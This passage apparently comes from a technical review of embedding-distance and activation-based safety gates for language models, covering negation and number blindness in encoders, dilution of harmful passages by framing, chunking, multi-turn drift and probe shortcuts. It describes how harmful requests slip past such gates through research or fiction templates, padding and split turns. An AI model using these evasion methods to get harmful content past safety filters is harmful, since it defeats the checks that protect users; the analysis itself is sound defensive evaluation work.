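In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained six encoders on biomedical articles and compared three small groups of sentence pairs. For every encoder, negated pairs and pairs with an antonym had a higher average cosine than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. One encoder averaged 0.930 for negated pairs, 0.968 for antonym pairs and 0.652 for highly similar pairs.

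Blagec and colleagues call these results preliminary because they had only 13 negated, 7 antonym and 11 highly similar pairs. Word overlap probably confounds this comparison too, since the similar pairs came from a benchmark of naturally written sentences, while a negated pair can differ by a single word. The encoders are also much older designs than those in most current gates.

*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested eight newer encoders on a similar comparison. One original sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and its paraphrase is "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". With the encoder gte-base-en-v1.5, the original had a cosine of 0.82 with the paraphrase and 0.94 with its own negation. Across all the sentences with a close paraphrase, the encoders scored the paraphrase higher than the negation 77% of the time. They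 must therefore respond to negation to some extent, because word overlap alone would usually give the negation the higher score.

Another way to control for overlap is to compare two edits of the same size. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either "not" or an article such as "the" at random places in a sentence. On short Dutch descriptions of job skills, an encoder for Dutch separated the two edits almost completely, with "not" moving the embedding farther. With fastText, an older encoder, the article moved it farther. The test is crude because random insertion makes some sentences ungrammatical, but like Frias's balanced pairs, it suggests that the response to negation depends heavily on the encoder.

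Large recent encoders still have trouble with other kinds of small changes. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested two encoders, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 12 billion. An encoder passed if it placed a text closer to its paraphrase than to a text with similar words and a different meaning. Both were nearly perfect when the similarly worded text differed in a name or another entity, but did much worse when it differed in an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to whom.

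### Numbers are a harder case

The evidence against encoders is stronger for quantities, where word overlap can't explain the errors. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two answers an encoder places closer to a question. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers might be "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" and "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". They differ only in the number, so they overlap with the question almost equally. Thirteen encoders chose correctly 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

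Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, compared short phrases such as "3 meters". In both of the encoders they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two phrases are similar strings. They also ranked 24 encoders by how often each gave the nearer quantity the higher similarity. Nomic-embed-text-v1.5, the encoder in Frias's drift guard, came 21st, with 64% correct. An mxbai encoder came 16th, although mxbai was one of the two best at recognizing reversals in Frias's tests. An operator therefore can't assume that an encoder that handles "not" well will also detect a tenfold change in a dose.

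Opitz and Michail tested whether the embeddings contained the information but cosine hid it by weighting every entry equally. They trained a simple linear model to reweight the entries, but the average rank correlation with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because the scores are in the wrong order.

### Encoders trained to respect negation

Reweighting works better for negation. Cao gave more weight to the embedding entries that best separated paraphrases from negations, without retraining the encoder. The share of correct choices rose from 77% to 82%. On a harder test that combined negation with antonyms and offered three candidates (33% by guessing), reweighting with 500 training examples raised the average from 59% to 75%. An operator could add such weights to an existing gate with little effort, although Cao didn't test them in one.

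Retraining the encoder has a larger effect but takes more resources. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* describes HedgeMPNet, a version of the encoder MPNet trained further on about 31,000 sentences. The training moved each sentence's embedding away from those of four negated versions and closer to those of two hedged versions. The cosine between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" was 0.81 with MPNet and 0.39 with HedgeMPNet.

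On NevIR, a search benchmark in which an encoder must rank two contrasting documents correctly for two queries, MPNet's score rose from 8.1%, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing, to 40.6%. But its average scores on ordinary tasks fell, from 43.1 to 35.8 on retrieval and from 43.7 to 36.9 on clustering. This could matter for a gate, which has to match a new text to its anchors before any negation becomes relevant.

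Frias mentions this kind of training in connection with weakened obligations because it includes hedging. But the training treats "I will probably go to school" as similar to "I will go to school", and its list of hedging words includes "should". An encoder trained this way may be even less sensitive to a change from "must" to "should". This might help a deny gate, since adding "probably" to a dangerous instruction doesn't make it safe. Frias names negation-aware encoders as a direction for future work but didn't test one.

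### Warnings and instructions

A harm gate has a similar problem when a warning and an instruction share most of their words. "Mix bleach with ammonia" and "Never mix bleach with ammonia" have a Jaccard index of 0.8, but the second is standard safety advice. A deny gate that uses the first sentence as an anchor is likely to block the warning. An allow gate that stores the warning as an example of a good answer is likely to pass the instruction, which is the more dangerous error, just as the drift guard passed "administer".

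The other half of Frias's finding also applies to deny gates. If distant wording lowers the score more than opposite meaning does, a harmful instruction worded differently from the anchor can score lower than a warning that repeats the anchor's words. Any threshold low enough to block the instruction then also blocks the warning.

Quotation may cause false alarms for the same reason. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested an output gate for email assistants that flags replies for resembling stored emails too closely. It flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies by one model, including every reply that correctly quoted an email or reused a template as the user had asked, but none of the 48 ordinary acknowledgements. The gate is an extreme case because it measures word overlap directly and uses no embeddings. A distance gate on outputs could still raise a false alarm when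 a model quotes a scam email to explain what is wrong with it.

A two-sided gate might do better if its operator paired each harmful anchor with a warning in nearly the same words. The shared vocabulary would largely cancel out, leaving mainly the difference between "do this" and "never do this". That difference would be measurable with the best encoders in Frias's tests, but might be almost zero with the drift guard's encoder. None of his three repairs tried this.

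Nobody seems to have tested a harm gate with all four combinations of meaning and wording, either on prompts or on outputs. XSTest comes closest because it includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, but its pairs typically differ in the target of an action, not in whether the text recommends or forbids it. It also contains only questions, whereas warnings are more common in answers. Frias's texts were short instructions, but the safety of an answer several paragraphs long may depend on a single "never". That word will probably change the answer's embedding even less than one word changed the embedding of the sentence about the study drug.

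## How much does framing change the verdict?

Framing often adds a lot of harmless text, such as a story around a request or a paragraph about why someone needs the answer. The gate embeds the frame and the content together, so its one score reflects both. A short harmful passage may hardly change the embedding of a long harmless text, just as a single "never" may hardly change it.

### Mixing a passage with its surroundings

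Suppose the embedding of a whole text is a weighted average of two vectors of length one, *p* for a harmful passage and *s* for its surroundings. If the passage makes up a share *w* of the text, the cosine of the whole to an anchor *a* is

[w(p · a) + (1 − w)(s · a)] / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)(p · s))

The numerator averages the two parts' cosines to the anchor, and the denominator is the length of the mixed vector. Suppose the passage has a cosine of 0.85 to the anchor, the surrounding text has a cosine of 0.2 to the anchor, and the two parts have a cosine of 0.3 to each other. With equal shares, the numerator is 0.525 and the denominator is √0.65, or about 0.81, so the whole text has a cosine of about 0.65 to the anchor.

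| Harmful share of the text | Cosine of the whole text to the anchor |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 0.28 |

A deny gate with a threshold of 0.65 only just blocks the text that is half harmful, and it passes the text that is one-fifth harmful. A threshold of 0.37 would block both, but in API7's tests some harmless requests scored 0.46 or more with every encoder.

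The text around a harmful passage matters as much as the passage's length. If the surrounding text is about the same subject, with a cosine of 0.6 to the anchor and 0.7 to the passage, a text that is one fifth harmful scores 0.68 and the gate blocks it. A dangerous paragraph is therefore easier to catch in a chemistry lesson than in a long family story.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, proved an exact version of this for averages of *k* sentence embeddings of length one. If D is the average cosine distance between pairs of sentences, the average cosine distance from a sentence to the whole is

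1 − √(1 − D(k − 1)/k)

For ten sentences, this is 0.15 if D is 0.3 and 0.39 if D is 0.7. The more the sentences differ, the worse the single vector represents each of them.

Real encoders process all the words in a text together instead of averaging the embeddings of its sentences, so Gao and colleagues tested the formula on bge-large. They took 600 groups of ten sentences from scientific papers, some consecutive and others random, joined each group into one text, and compared its embedding with the ten separate embeddings. The rank correlation between D and the distance from the sentences to the whole text was 0.88, so the formula's main prediction seems to hold for real encoders too.

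An encoder that accepts longer texts doesn't solve the problem. *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026), a paper on document search, points out that current encoders routinely process 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Their input includes the decisive passage, but the vector they produce is still far from that passage's own vector.

### Scoring the text in chunks

A gate can avoid this dilution by splitting a text into chunks, embedding each one and keeping the highest score. In the example, a chunk that contains only the harmful passage scores 0.85 however long the rest of the text is. Chunking could help most with outputs because of their length.

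Each additional chunk is another chance for a false alarm, just as each additional codebook entry is. If the gate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless chunks and the errors are independent, it blocks 18% of harmless texts with 20 chunks. To keep the rate at 1% of texts, the gate could wrongly block only about 0.05% of harmless chunks. That would require a threshold that blocks fewer chunks, so the gate would miss more harmful passages. The real increase in false alarms is probably smaller because chunks of the same text resemble one another.

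Chunking also removes context. If "never do any of the following" ends up in one chunk and the list in the next, the gate scores the list as though it were advice. A quotation can likewise be separated from the sentence that condemns it. Chunking can hide harm that exists only in combination, as when several harmless facts about a person together reveal where they live. Overlapping chunks help when a passage straddles a boundary, but they require more encoder runs and cannot reconnect facts that are pages apart.

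An allow gate would need the opposite rule, keeping the lowest score, since otherwise it would admit a whole text because of one on-topic paragraph. But then a polite closing line could make the gate reject a good answer.

### Harmful requests in harmless-looking templates

The clearest measurement of how framing affects a harmful prompt comes from *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026). The paper encoded prompts with bge-small, which HoloAegis also uses, and trained classifiers to estimate the probability of harm from each embedding. By default, Reflex-Guard blocks a prompt if this probability is at least 0.25. Its classifier isn't a distance gate, but it also classifies each prompt from a single vector.

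Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 harmful requests inside templates that look like ordinary research or teaching scenarios. The classifier gave them an average probability of being harmful of 0.05, compared with 0.002 for harmless prompts and 0.79 for 60 harmful prompts with meaningless characters attached. At the default threshold, Reflex-Guard caught all the prompts with meaningless characters and none of the templated ones. The researchers suggest that meaningless characters add little to the embedding, while a harmless-looking frame moves it toward the harmless prompts.

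Lowering the threshold to 0.03 caught all 60 templated requests, but recall fell to 75% at 0.04 and zero at 0.07.

It is unclear how many harmless prompts the classifier blocks at a threshold of 0.03. Ahmed and colleagues report no false positives at 0.03 among 2,000 harmless prompts, the highest of which scored 0.027. But they also report 95.2% precision and 95.9% recall for the same classifier at 0.25, which means it blocked about 5% of harmless prompts if half the test prompts were harmful. A lower threshold would block those prompts too, so unless the two results come from different sets of prompts, the false positive rate at 0.03 is at least 5% and could be much higher.

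The scores reported for the templated requests are also inconsistent. The paper puts most of them between 0.019 and 0.023, which a threshold of 0.03 would miss, but the average of 0.05 fits the reported recall much better.

Even a correct false positive rate on these prompts would be weak evidence about harmless uses of the same frames, because the harmless prompts all came from one general collection. The paper doesn't report testing harmless requests in the templates used for the 60 requests. Ahmed and colleagues suggest applying the 0.03 threshold only to prompts that mention research, education or an assigned role. This would spare most users the strictest check but apply it to students and teachers who explain their purpose.

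Templates also cause trouble for classifiers that read the text directly. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes one such classifier, and its error analysis found that several of the harmful prompts the classifier missed were set in elaborate fiction or role-play. An attacker who optimizes wording against a known encoder could probably evade a gate more reliably than any fixed template does.

### Off-topic questions with borrowed vocabulary

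With an allow gate, the frame has to bring a text closer to the anchors. The export-control terms that Rzepka and colleagues put in front of off-topic questions were an attempt at this. They drew one to five terms at random from a list of 6,582 and took the questions from two Japanese safety datasets, one supplying 34 questions and the other 336. The share refused on the larger set depended heavily on the encoder:

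| Encoder | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Trained classifier, 1 term | Trained classifier, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |

With bge-multilingual-gemma2, the centroid gate refused 98.5% to 100% of the questions in both sets, regardless of the number of terms. With multilingual-e5-large-instruct and five terms, it refused 9% of the larger set and 18% of the smaller one. The centroid gate's advantage over the trained classifier therefore depends on the encoder. With three of the five encoders, the classifier refused more questions than the centroid gate in both sets at every number of terms.

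Rzepka and colleagues measured only refusals of off-topic questions. A gate that refused everything would score 100% throughout, so even the best result in the table doesn't show that the gate works. Their gate probably doesn't refuse everything, because they chose its threshold for accuracy on both on-topic and off-topic questions. But they don't report that accuracy, and they measured it on the same on-topic questions they used to compute the centroid, so we don't know how many new on-topic questions the gate would accept.

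They explain the near-perfect result by saying that extra terms dilute a question and push it away from the centre of a tight cluster. Under the averaging formula, this happens only if the string of terms is far from the centroid. That is possible, since the centroid is an average of short questions and a list of random technical terms doesn't resemble one. But then an exporter who pastes a product list into a genuine question might also be refused.

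The study also has no results for the Japanese questions without added terms. English translations of the 34 questions offer a rough baseline. With multilingual-e5-large-instruct, the centroid gate refused all 34 English questions without added terms, 25 of the Japanese questions with one added term, and 6 with five. The added terms probably account for most of the decline, because the drop from 25 to 6 occurred between two tests in Japanese.

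### The same answer in different frames

Measuring the effect of framing on outputs likewise requires keeping the answer fixed while changing its frame. No such test of an embedding-distance gate seems to exist. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) built pairs of prompts with the same goal but different framing, and pairs with the same framing but different goals, but they used them to train a detector on activations.

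For outputs, the closest evidence comes from automatic judges, systems that classify an answer as safe or unsafe given the request. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals, then added fixed text before or after each one without changing the answer itself. They tested nine such framings on eight judges, seven of them language models and one a keyword rule. A flip is a correct verdict that becomes wrong when the framing is added.

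| Judge | Highest flip rate, harmful answers made to sound safe | Highest flip rate, refusals made to sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 1.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Keyword rule | 0.0% | 100% |

Language-model judges can give different verdicts on the same text, so Zhou and colleagues also measured how often this happens. GPT-4o-mini's verdict changed for 0.5% of answers and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's for 1.5%. Framing had no measurable effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b beyond this variation. The flips on Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, were largely systematic. Under its worst framing, 11.9% of the harmful answers flipped in all three repeats.

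Framings that changed only the tone flipped few correct verdicts, 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. Those that also added a new claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3%, respectively. Some framings made a judge stricter. One led Llama Guard 4 to flag 16 harmful answers it had previously missed, without missing any it had previously flagged.

A distance gate would probably respond differently from a judge, because an average depends more on the frame's length than on its effect on a reader. In the earlier example, surrounding text that makes up a tenth of the total lowers the score only from 0.85 to 0.84. A one-sentence preface to a long answer might therefore hardly affect the gate, even if it persuades a judge.

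*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025), however, reports a contrary result for a detector that embeds several of a model's answers and checks how much they differ. In some cases, a refusal and a harmful answer began with the same words, which dominated both embeddings and made them too similar for the detector to notice the attack. A short preface may therefore strongly affect the verdict if the answer is also short or the encoder gives extra weight to the beginning.

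Rewriting the whole answer is a stronger test because it changes every sentence. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to restyle answers as lists, news or stories. With the story version, the share of harmful answers that three trained judges missed rose by 24, 20 and 12 percentage points, although the restyling had almost no effect on human verdicts. For Llama Guard, the share of harmless answers flagged as harmful rose by 6 points instead. The list version slightly improved every judge's accuracy. A rewrite can alter content as well as style, so these results isolate the effect of style less well than those of Zhou and colleagues. For a distance gate, turning instructions into a story would probably lower their similarity to an anchor written as instructions, but the size of the effect is unknown.

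Even a frame that isn't deceptive can change a verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the context, as many assistants do before they answer. On average, guard models' verdicts changed for 10.9% of user queries and 8.4% of answers. The researchers sampled 150 of the changed verdicts on answers and found that 64% had gone from right to wrong. A distance gate would have a similar problem if its operator embedded the retrieved documents along with the user's question, and probably a larger one if the documents were much longer than the question.

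### Harmless texts in alarming frames

The averaging formula also applies to a harmless text that contains alarming material. If half of a computer security lecture is a quoted attack, and its parts have the cosines in the first example, the lecture scores 0.65, the same as an attack padded with that much ordinary text. Raising the threshold enough to pass the lecture also passes the padded attack.

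A deny gate on a model's output could easily block a refusal. A model that answers "I can't explain how to hack a system" has done what its operator wants, but the sentence repeats the anchor "how to hack a system" word for word. If the gate blocked it, the user would still get no harmful help, but might see an error message instead of an explanation or an offer of safer assistance. A longer refusal that suggests alternatives would usually score as less similar to the anchor, because the repeated phrase makes up less of it.

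The refusal tests by Zhou and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of how framing affects a distance gate. One framing, which names harmful topics before the refusal, flipped no more than 1.8% of correct verdicts for any language-model judge. Those judges can recognize that the text still declines to help. A distance gate responds to topic words and has no separate step for recognizing a refusal, so it would probably do worse. When the framing sounded like compliance, the keyword rule flagged all 287 refusals it had previously judged correctly.

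A fair test of a distance gate would present the same harmful and harmless answers in several frames, such as fiction, news, research and advice. If a gate blocks 90% of harmful answers framed as advice but only 40% of the same answers framed as fiction, its recall depends on the frame. The harmless answers are needed to check whether the gate blocks text because of its frame rather than its content.

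### Harm spread over several turns

A conversation can also hide harm by spreading it across messages that look innocent on their own. According to *GLiGuard*, many of the unsafe prompts its classifier missed on Aegis 2.0 were short fragments such as "Yes, that is the one", which annotators had labelled after reading the whole conversation. Some of the prompts the codebook gate missed on Aegis 2.0 may also be such fragments, which no gate could recognize as unsafe from their text alone.

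Embedding the whole conversation brings back the dilution problem. If the harmful message is one of five equally long ones, it makes up a fifth of the text, and in the first example the score falls to 0.37. Li and colleagues tried to avoid both problems in HoloAegis by tracking how the conversation's embedding moves. They keep two running averages, a fast one that gives more weight to recent turns and a slow one that changes gradually. The drift score is the cosine distance between them:

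D = 1 − s_fast · s_slow

Suppose a conversation's embeddings stay at (1, 0) for several turns and then move to (0, 1). Each new turn gets a weight of one half in the fast average and one tenth in the slow one, and both averages are rescaled to length one after each turn. The drift, D, rises from 0 to 0.22 after the first turn on the new subject and to 0.43 after the second. It would rise just as much if the change of subject were harmless, such as from recipes to mortgages. A conversation that was harmful from the start and never changed subject would have a drift of zero.

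On 496 conversations, a simple classifier trained on the drift features reached an AUC of 0.730 (95% confidence interval 0.647 to 0.810). Using only the last turn gave 0.656 (0.562 to 0.737), and a single running average gave 0.684. The intervals overlap, and Li and colleagues call the result promising but not decisive. They don't say where the conversations came from, so it isn't clear whether the harmful and harmless ones were similar in length or subject.

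Conversation length alone can reveal which conversations in a dataset are harmful. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, found that in CoSafe, an existing collection, every harmful conversation has three user turns and every harmless one has a single turn, so counting turns gives an AUC of 1. They therefore built a benchmark in which every conversation has eight user turns and each type of harmful conversation has harmless counterparts on matching topics.

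Their own drift measure is the cosine distance between the user's stated purpose at the start and a summary of the conversation so far. They combined it with measures of how much sensitive information has accumulated and how far the model's refusals have declined. An untrained weighted sum of the three reached an AUC of only about 0.60 on a reworded version of the benchmark. Language models that read the full transcripts scored close to 1.0 on the same version, so the conversations contained enough information to separate the two groups.

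Training on sequences of embeddings may recover more of that information. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) embedded each turn with an encoder trained for safety and passed the embeddings to a recurrent network, which updates a stored summary after every turn. It reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for each of two existing guard models. The vendor tested its own product, using 210 harmful and 800 harmless conversations. The harmful ones had a median of seven turns and the harmless ones four, so some of the network's advantage could have come from conversation length.

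## Does measuring distance inside the language model work better?

It probably does for prompts. Distance rules that use a language model's own activations have done well on harmless questions that contain alarming words, which ordinary embeddings handle badly. But these rules require access to the model's internals, and they can still fail on prompts unlike the examples used to set their anchors. For outputs, the main evidence is one small pilot.

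### What the gate reads

A language model processes a prompt in layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, using the tokens before it, so the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. A gate can use this vector in place of an encoder's embedding and otherwise work as before.

The operator needs to read these vectors while the model runs, which is easy with an open model on the operator's own machines. A company that pays for access to someone else's model usually gets only text back. Where the vectors are available, the gate adds almost no computation, because the model already produces them. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that its gate adds less than 0.001% to the computation needed to process the prompt.

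Activations might also contain information that a general encoder discards. An encoder learns to place similar texts close together, and two requests about knives are similar even if only one is dangerous. A chat model learns which requests to refuse, so its activations have to differ between the two requests.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested their gate on models before and after instruction training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, instruction training raised the gate's average F1 on eight sets of prompts from 78.3 to 88.3 (out of 100). On XSTest, the set of alarming-sounding questions, F1 rose from 76.3 to 97.4, a score that amounts to about ten mistakes in 446 questions. HoloAegis, which uses an ordinary encoder, had an AUC of only 0.625 on XSTest.

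That comparison is uneven because HoloAegis had only a few XSTest questions for its anchors, while Chrabąszcz and colleagues used the large training set of WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. When they built the same gate from a different collection, Aegis, its F1 on XSTest was 79.4. No one seems to have directly compared activations with ordinary embeddings using the same rule and examples.

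### Class means and Mahalanobis distance

The gate is called Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, or MLPM (earlier, Latent Prototype Moderation). It averages the activations of harmful training prompts to get one anchor and those of safe prompts to get another. It then measures the Mahalanobis distance from a new prompt's activation *h* to each class mean μ:

d(h, μ) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much activations vary in each direction within a class. If the activations' entries vary independently, the formula divides each difference by that entry's standard deviation and then takes the straight-line distance. A difference therefore counts more in a direction where prompts of the same class vary little.

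Suppose activations have two entries, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The safe mean is (6, 1), the harmful mean is (6, 3), and a new prompt is at (12, 2.8).

| | To the safe mean | To the harmful mean | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.998 | 0.973 | Safe |
| Mahalanobis distance | √(1.5² + 3.6²) = 3.90 | √(1.5² + 0.4²) = 1.55 | Harmful |

The first entry of the prompt's vector is unusually large, which turns the vector toward the safe mean. Mahalanobis distance gives that entry less weight because it varies a lot. It gives more weight to the second entry, which varies little and almost matches that of the harmful mean.

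MLPM uses the same Σ for both classes, so the terms that are quadratic in *h* cancel when one squared distance is subtracted from the other:

d(h, μ_safe)² − d(h, μ_harm)² = 2hᵀΣ⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe) + constant

The points equally far from both means therefore form a flat boundary, the same shape that a linear classifier learns. MLPM turns the distances at each layer into a probability of harm and combines the layers with weights learned from labelled prompts. Many of these weights become zero during training, so the gate uses only some of the layers.

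Replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance raised average F1 by 4 to 7 points across four models when the gate used several layers, and by 6 to 10 points when it used only the last layer.

The improvement may not carry over to other setups. Activations in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 entries, so Σ has about 8.4 million distinct values to estimate. Chrabąszcz and colleagues use an estimator that stabilizes Σ when examples are limited. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) tried Mahalanobis distance on features extracted from activations, using no harmful examples and a separate covariance for each cluster of safe ones. Mahalanobis distance did worse than two simpler distances on all but one of the models with at least 8 billion parameters.

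Chrabąszcz and colleagues compared MLPM with guard models, which are language models trained specifically to classify harmful text. These are the average F1 scores on the eight sets of prompts:

| Gate | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| MLPM on OLMo2-7B | 90.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 |
| MLPM on Llama-8B | 88.3 |
| MLPM on Mistral-7B | 87.6 |
| MLPM on Qwen3-8B | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 |
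| ShieldGemma-9B | 73.1 |

The useful range of F1 scores here is narrower than 0 to 100, because blocking every prompt in all eight sets would give an average of about 71, close to ShieldGemma's score. Two of the sets contain only harmful prompts, and a third is 90% harmful. MLPM scores well above 71, but its lead over WildGuard is small and depends on which language model it is applied to.

On seven sets of harmless prompts, MLPM wrongly flagged about 1% on average with these four models. Most of those prompts were exam questions, mathematics or code, which are easy to recognize as harmless. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, it flagged 1.5% to 3.9%. Those rates are high enough for wrong blocks to outnumber correct ones if harmful prompts are rare.

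Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested answering every flagged prompt with a fixed refusal. With Mistral, the share of harmful prompts that produced a harmful answer fell from 78.3% to 15.9%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.9% to 6.2%. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the results may be worse on prompts from other sources.

### Comparing gradients

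A gate can also compare gradients. A gradient lists how a small change to each weight in the model would affect the probability of a given answer. GradSafe, published in 2024, pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and computes the gradient. It then takes the cosine between this gradient and the average gradient of a few stored unsafe prompts. The comparison uses only the parts of the model where the gradients of unsafe prompts are much more similar to one another than to those of safe prompts. This may work because a model trained to refuse would need similar changes to accept harmful requests on any subject.

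GradSafe blocks a prompt if this score passes a single threshold. Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Gradient-Controlled Decoding*, call that threshold brittle because small changes to it can greatly change how many harmless prompts are blocked. In one of their examples, GradSafe flags "How do I whittle a knife?" but not the same question followed by "so I can kill my sister". The harmless question therefore has the higher score, so any threshold that blocks the harmful one also blocks the harmless one. When the scores of harmless and harmful prompts overlap like this, moving the threshold slightly can change whether many prompts of both kinds are blocked.

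Gradient-Controlled Decoding (GCD) also computes the gradient for a second anchor, the answer "Sorry", and flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. On ToxicChat, the best thresholds were about 0.25 for "Sure" and 0.40 for "Sorry". With these thresholds, GCD would not flag a prompt that scored 0.30 for "Sure" and 0.35 for "Sorry", although the "Sure" score alone would have been enough to flag it.

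The paper's false positive percentages divide the wrongly flagged prompts by all prompts, including harmful ones. Its precision, recall and dataset sizes make it possible to recover the counts and the usual rates:

| | GradSafe | GCD |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, harmful flagged | 190 of 200 (95.0%) | 182 of 200 (91.0%) |
| XSTest, harmless flagged | 32 of 250 (12.8%) | 15 of 250 (6.0%) |
| ToxicChat, harmful flagged | 243 of 366 (66.4%) | 266 of 366 (72.7%) |
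| ToxicChat, harmless flagged | 79 of 4,717 (1.7%) | 129 of 4,717 (2.7%) |

Chiniya and colleagues claim a 52% reduction in false positives across three test sets, but the reduction occurs only on XSTest. False positives rose by 63% on ToxicChat, and the third set, AdvBench, can't produce any because it has no harmless prompts.

The ToxicChat result also shows that the thresholds changed along with the number of anchors. If GCD had kept GradSafe's threshold for "Sure", the extra condition could only have reduced the number of prompts flagged. Since GCD flagged more, its "Sure" threshold must have been lower. Isolating the effect of the second anchor would require comparing false positives at equal recall.

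The GCD paper is also unclear about how its thresholds were set. One passage mentions a calibration set of 20 stored prompts, while another describes choosing the thresholds from results on ToxicChat and XSTest, which would inflate those results.

Even with the second anchor, GCD still flags the harmless knife question, and it flagged 15.6% of XSTest's harmless questions when used with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. It also needs the model's weights and a backward pass, which delayed the first word of an answer by 13 to 18 milliseconds. When GCD flags a prompt, it starts the answer with words such as "Sorry, I can't" and lets the model continue, so the rest of the answer isn't guaranteed to be a refusal.

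### Harm or surface patterns?

The strongest evidence against using activations comes from tests of probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, then tested it on prompts from those datasets and from others. They used seven language models.

| Test prompts | Classified correctly |
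|---|---|
| Held-out prompts from the training datasets | 98.8–100% |
| AdvBench, harmful, not used in training | 0.4–43.4% |
| HarmBench, harmful, not used in training | 0–30.5% |
| Dolly, harmless, not used in training | 79.2–95.2% |

Wang and colleagues then ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored 84% to 100% on held-out prompts from the training datasets, so high accuracy on those prompts doesn't require much understanding.

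In another control, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept their structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the structure of cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench by paraphrasing them, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% as harmless. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest.

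When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the answers were correct at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets. The probes had evidently learned an easier distinction than the one between safe and unsafe prompts.

The training data made that likely, because a probe could score well just by telling its two datasets apart. The training data also had no harmless prompts that copied the structure of harmful ones. Fomin trained probes on many datasets, and they lost much less when one was left out of training. Their AUC dropped by 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models, and common remedies such as reweighting the training examples didn't close the gap.

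Wang and colleagues did not test distance rules, but the problem should affect those rules too. At a single layer, MLPM's boundary between two means is flat, like a linear probe's. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, the cleaned prompts clustered with the harmful originals, so a distance rule would probably misclassify many of them. However, the plots show only the directions with the most variation, and harm could be visible in a direction they leave out.

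Mahalanobis distance could increase or reduce reliance on a shortcut, depending on the examples. Suppose every harmful example is a question and every safe one is a command. The examples within each class then vary little along the direction that separates questions from commands, so the formula gives that direction extra weight. If each class contains both questions and commands, the examples within each class vary more along that direction, and the formula gives it less weight.

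MLPM's own results show how much the training examples matter. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so F1 scores on it convert directly to recall. With Mistral, MLPM caught 98% of the prompts after training on WildGuardMix, 62% after training on Aegis and 52% after training on ToxicChat. These results are far better than those of Wang and colleagues' probes, but an operator who saw only the first would have badly overestimated the gate.

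### Separating the goal from the framing

A more ambitious approach is to train the gate to separate a prompt's goal from its framing. Farzam and colleagues did this using their matched pairs of prompts, which share either a goal or a framing. The pairs come from a set of 6,269 prompts, most of which GPT-4.1 wrote by reworking existing jailbreaks and harmless requests. One goal, cheating in online exams, was framed as a film script in one prompt and as a cyberpunk story in another.

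They then trained a small network that reads a language model's activations and outputs two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Training moves the goal vectors of prompts with the same goal closer together, and the framing vectors of prompts with the same framing closer together. It also discourages the two vectors from aligning and requires them to contain enough information to reconstruct the original activation.

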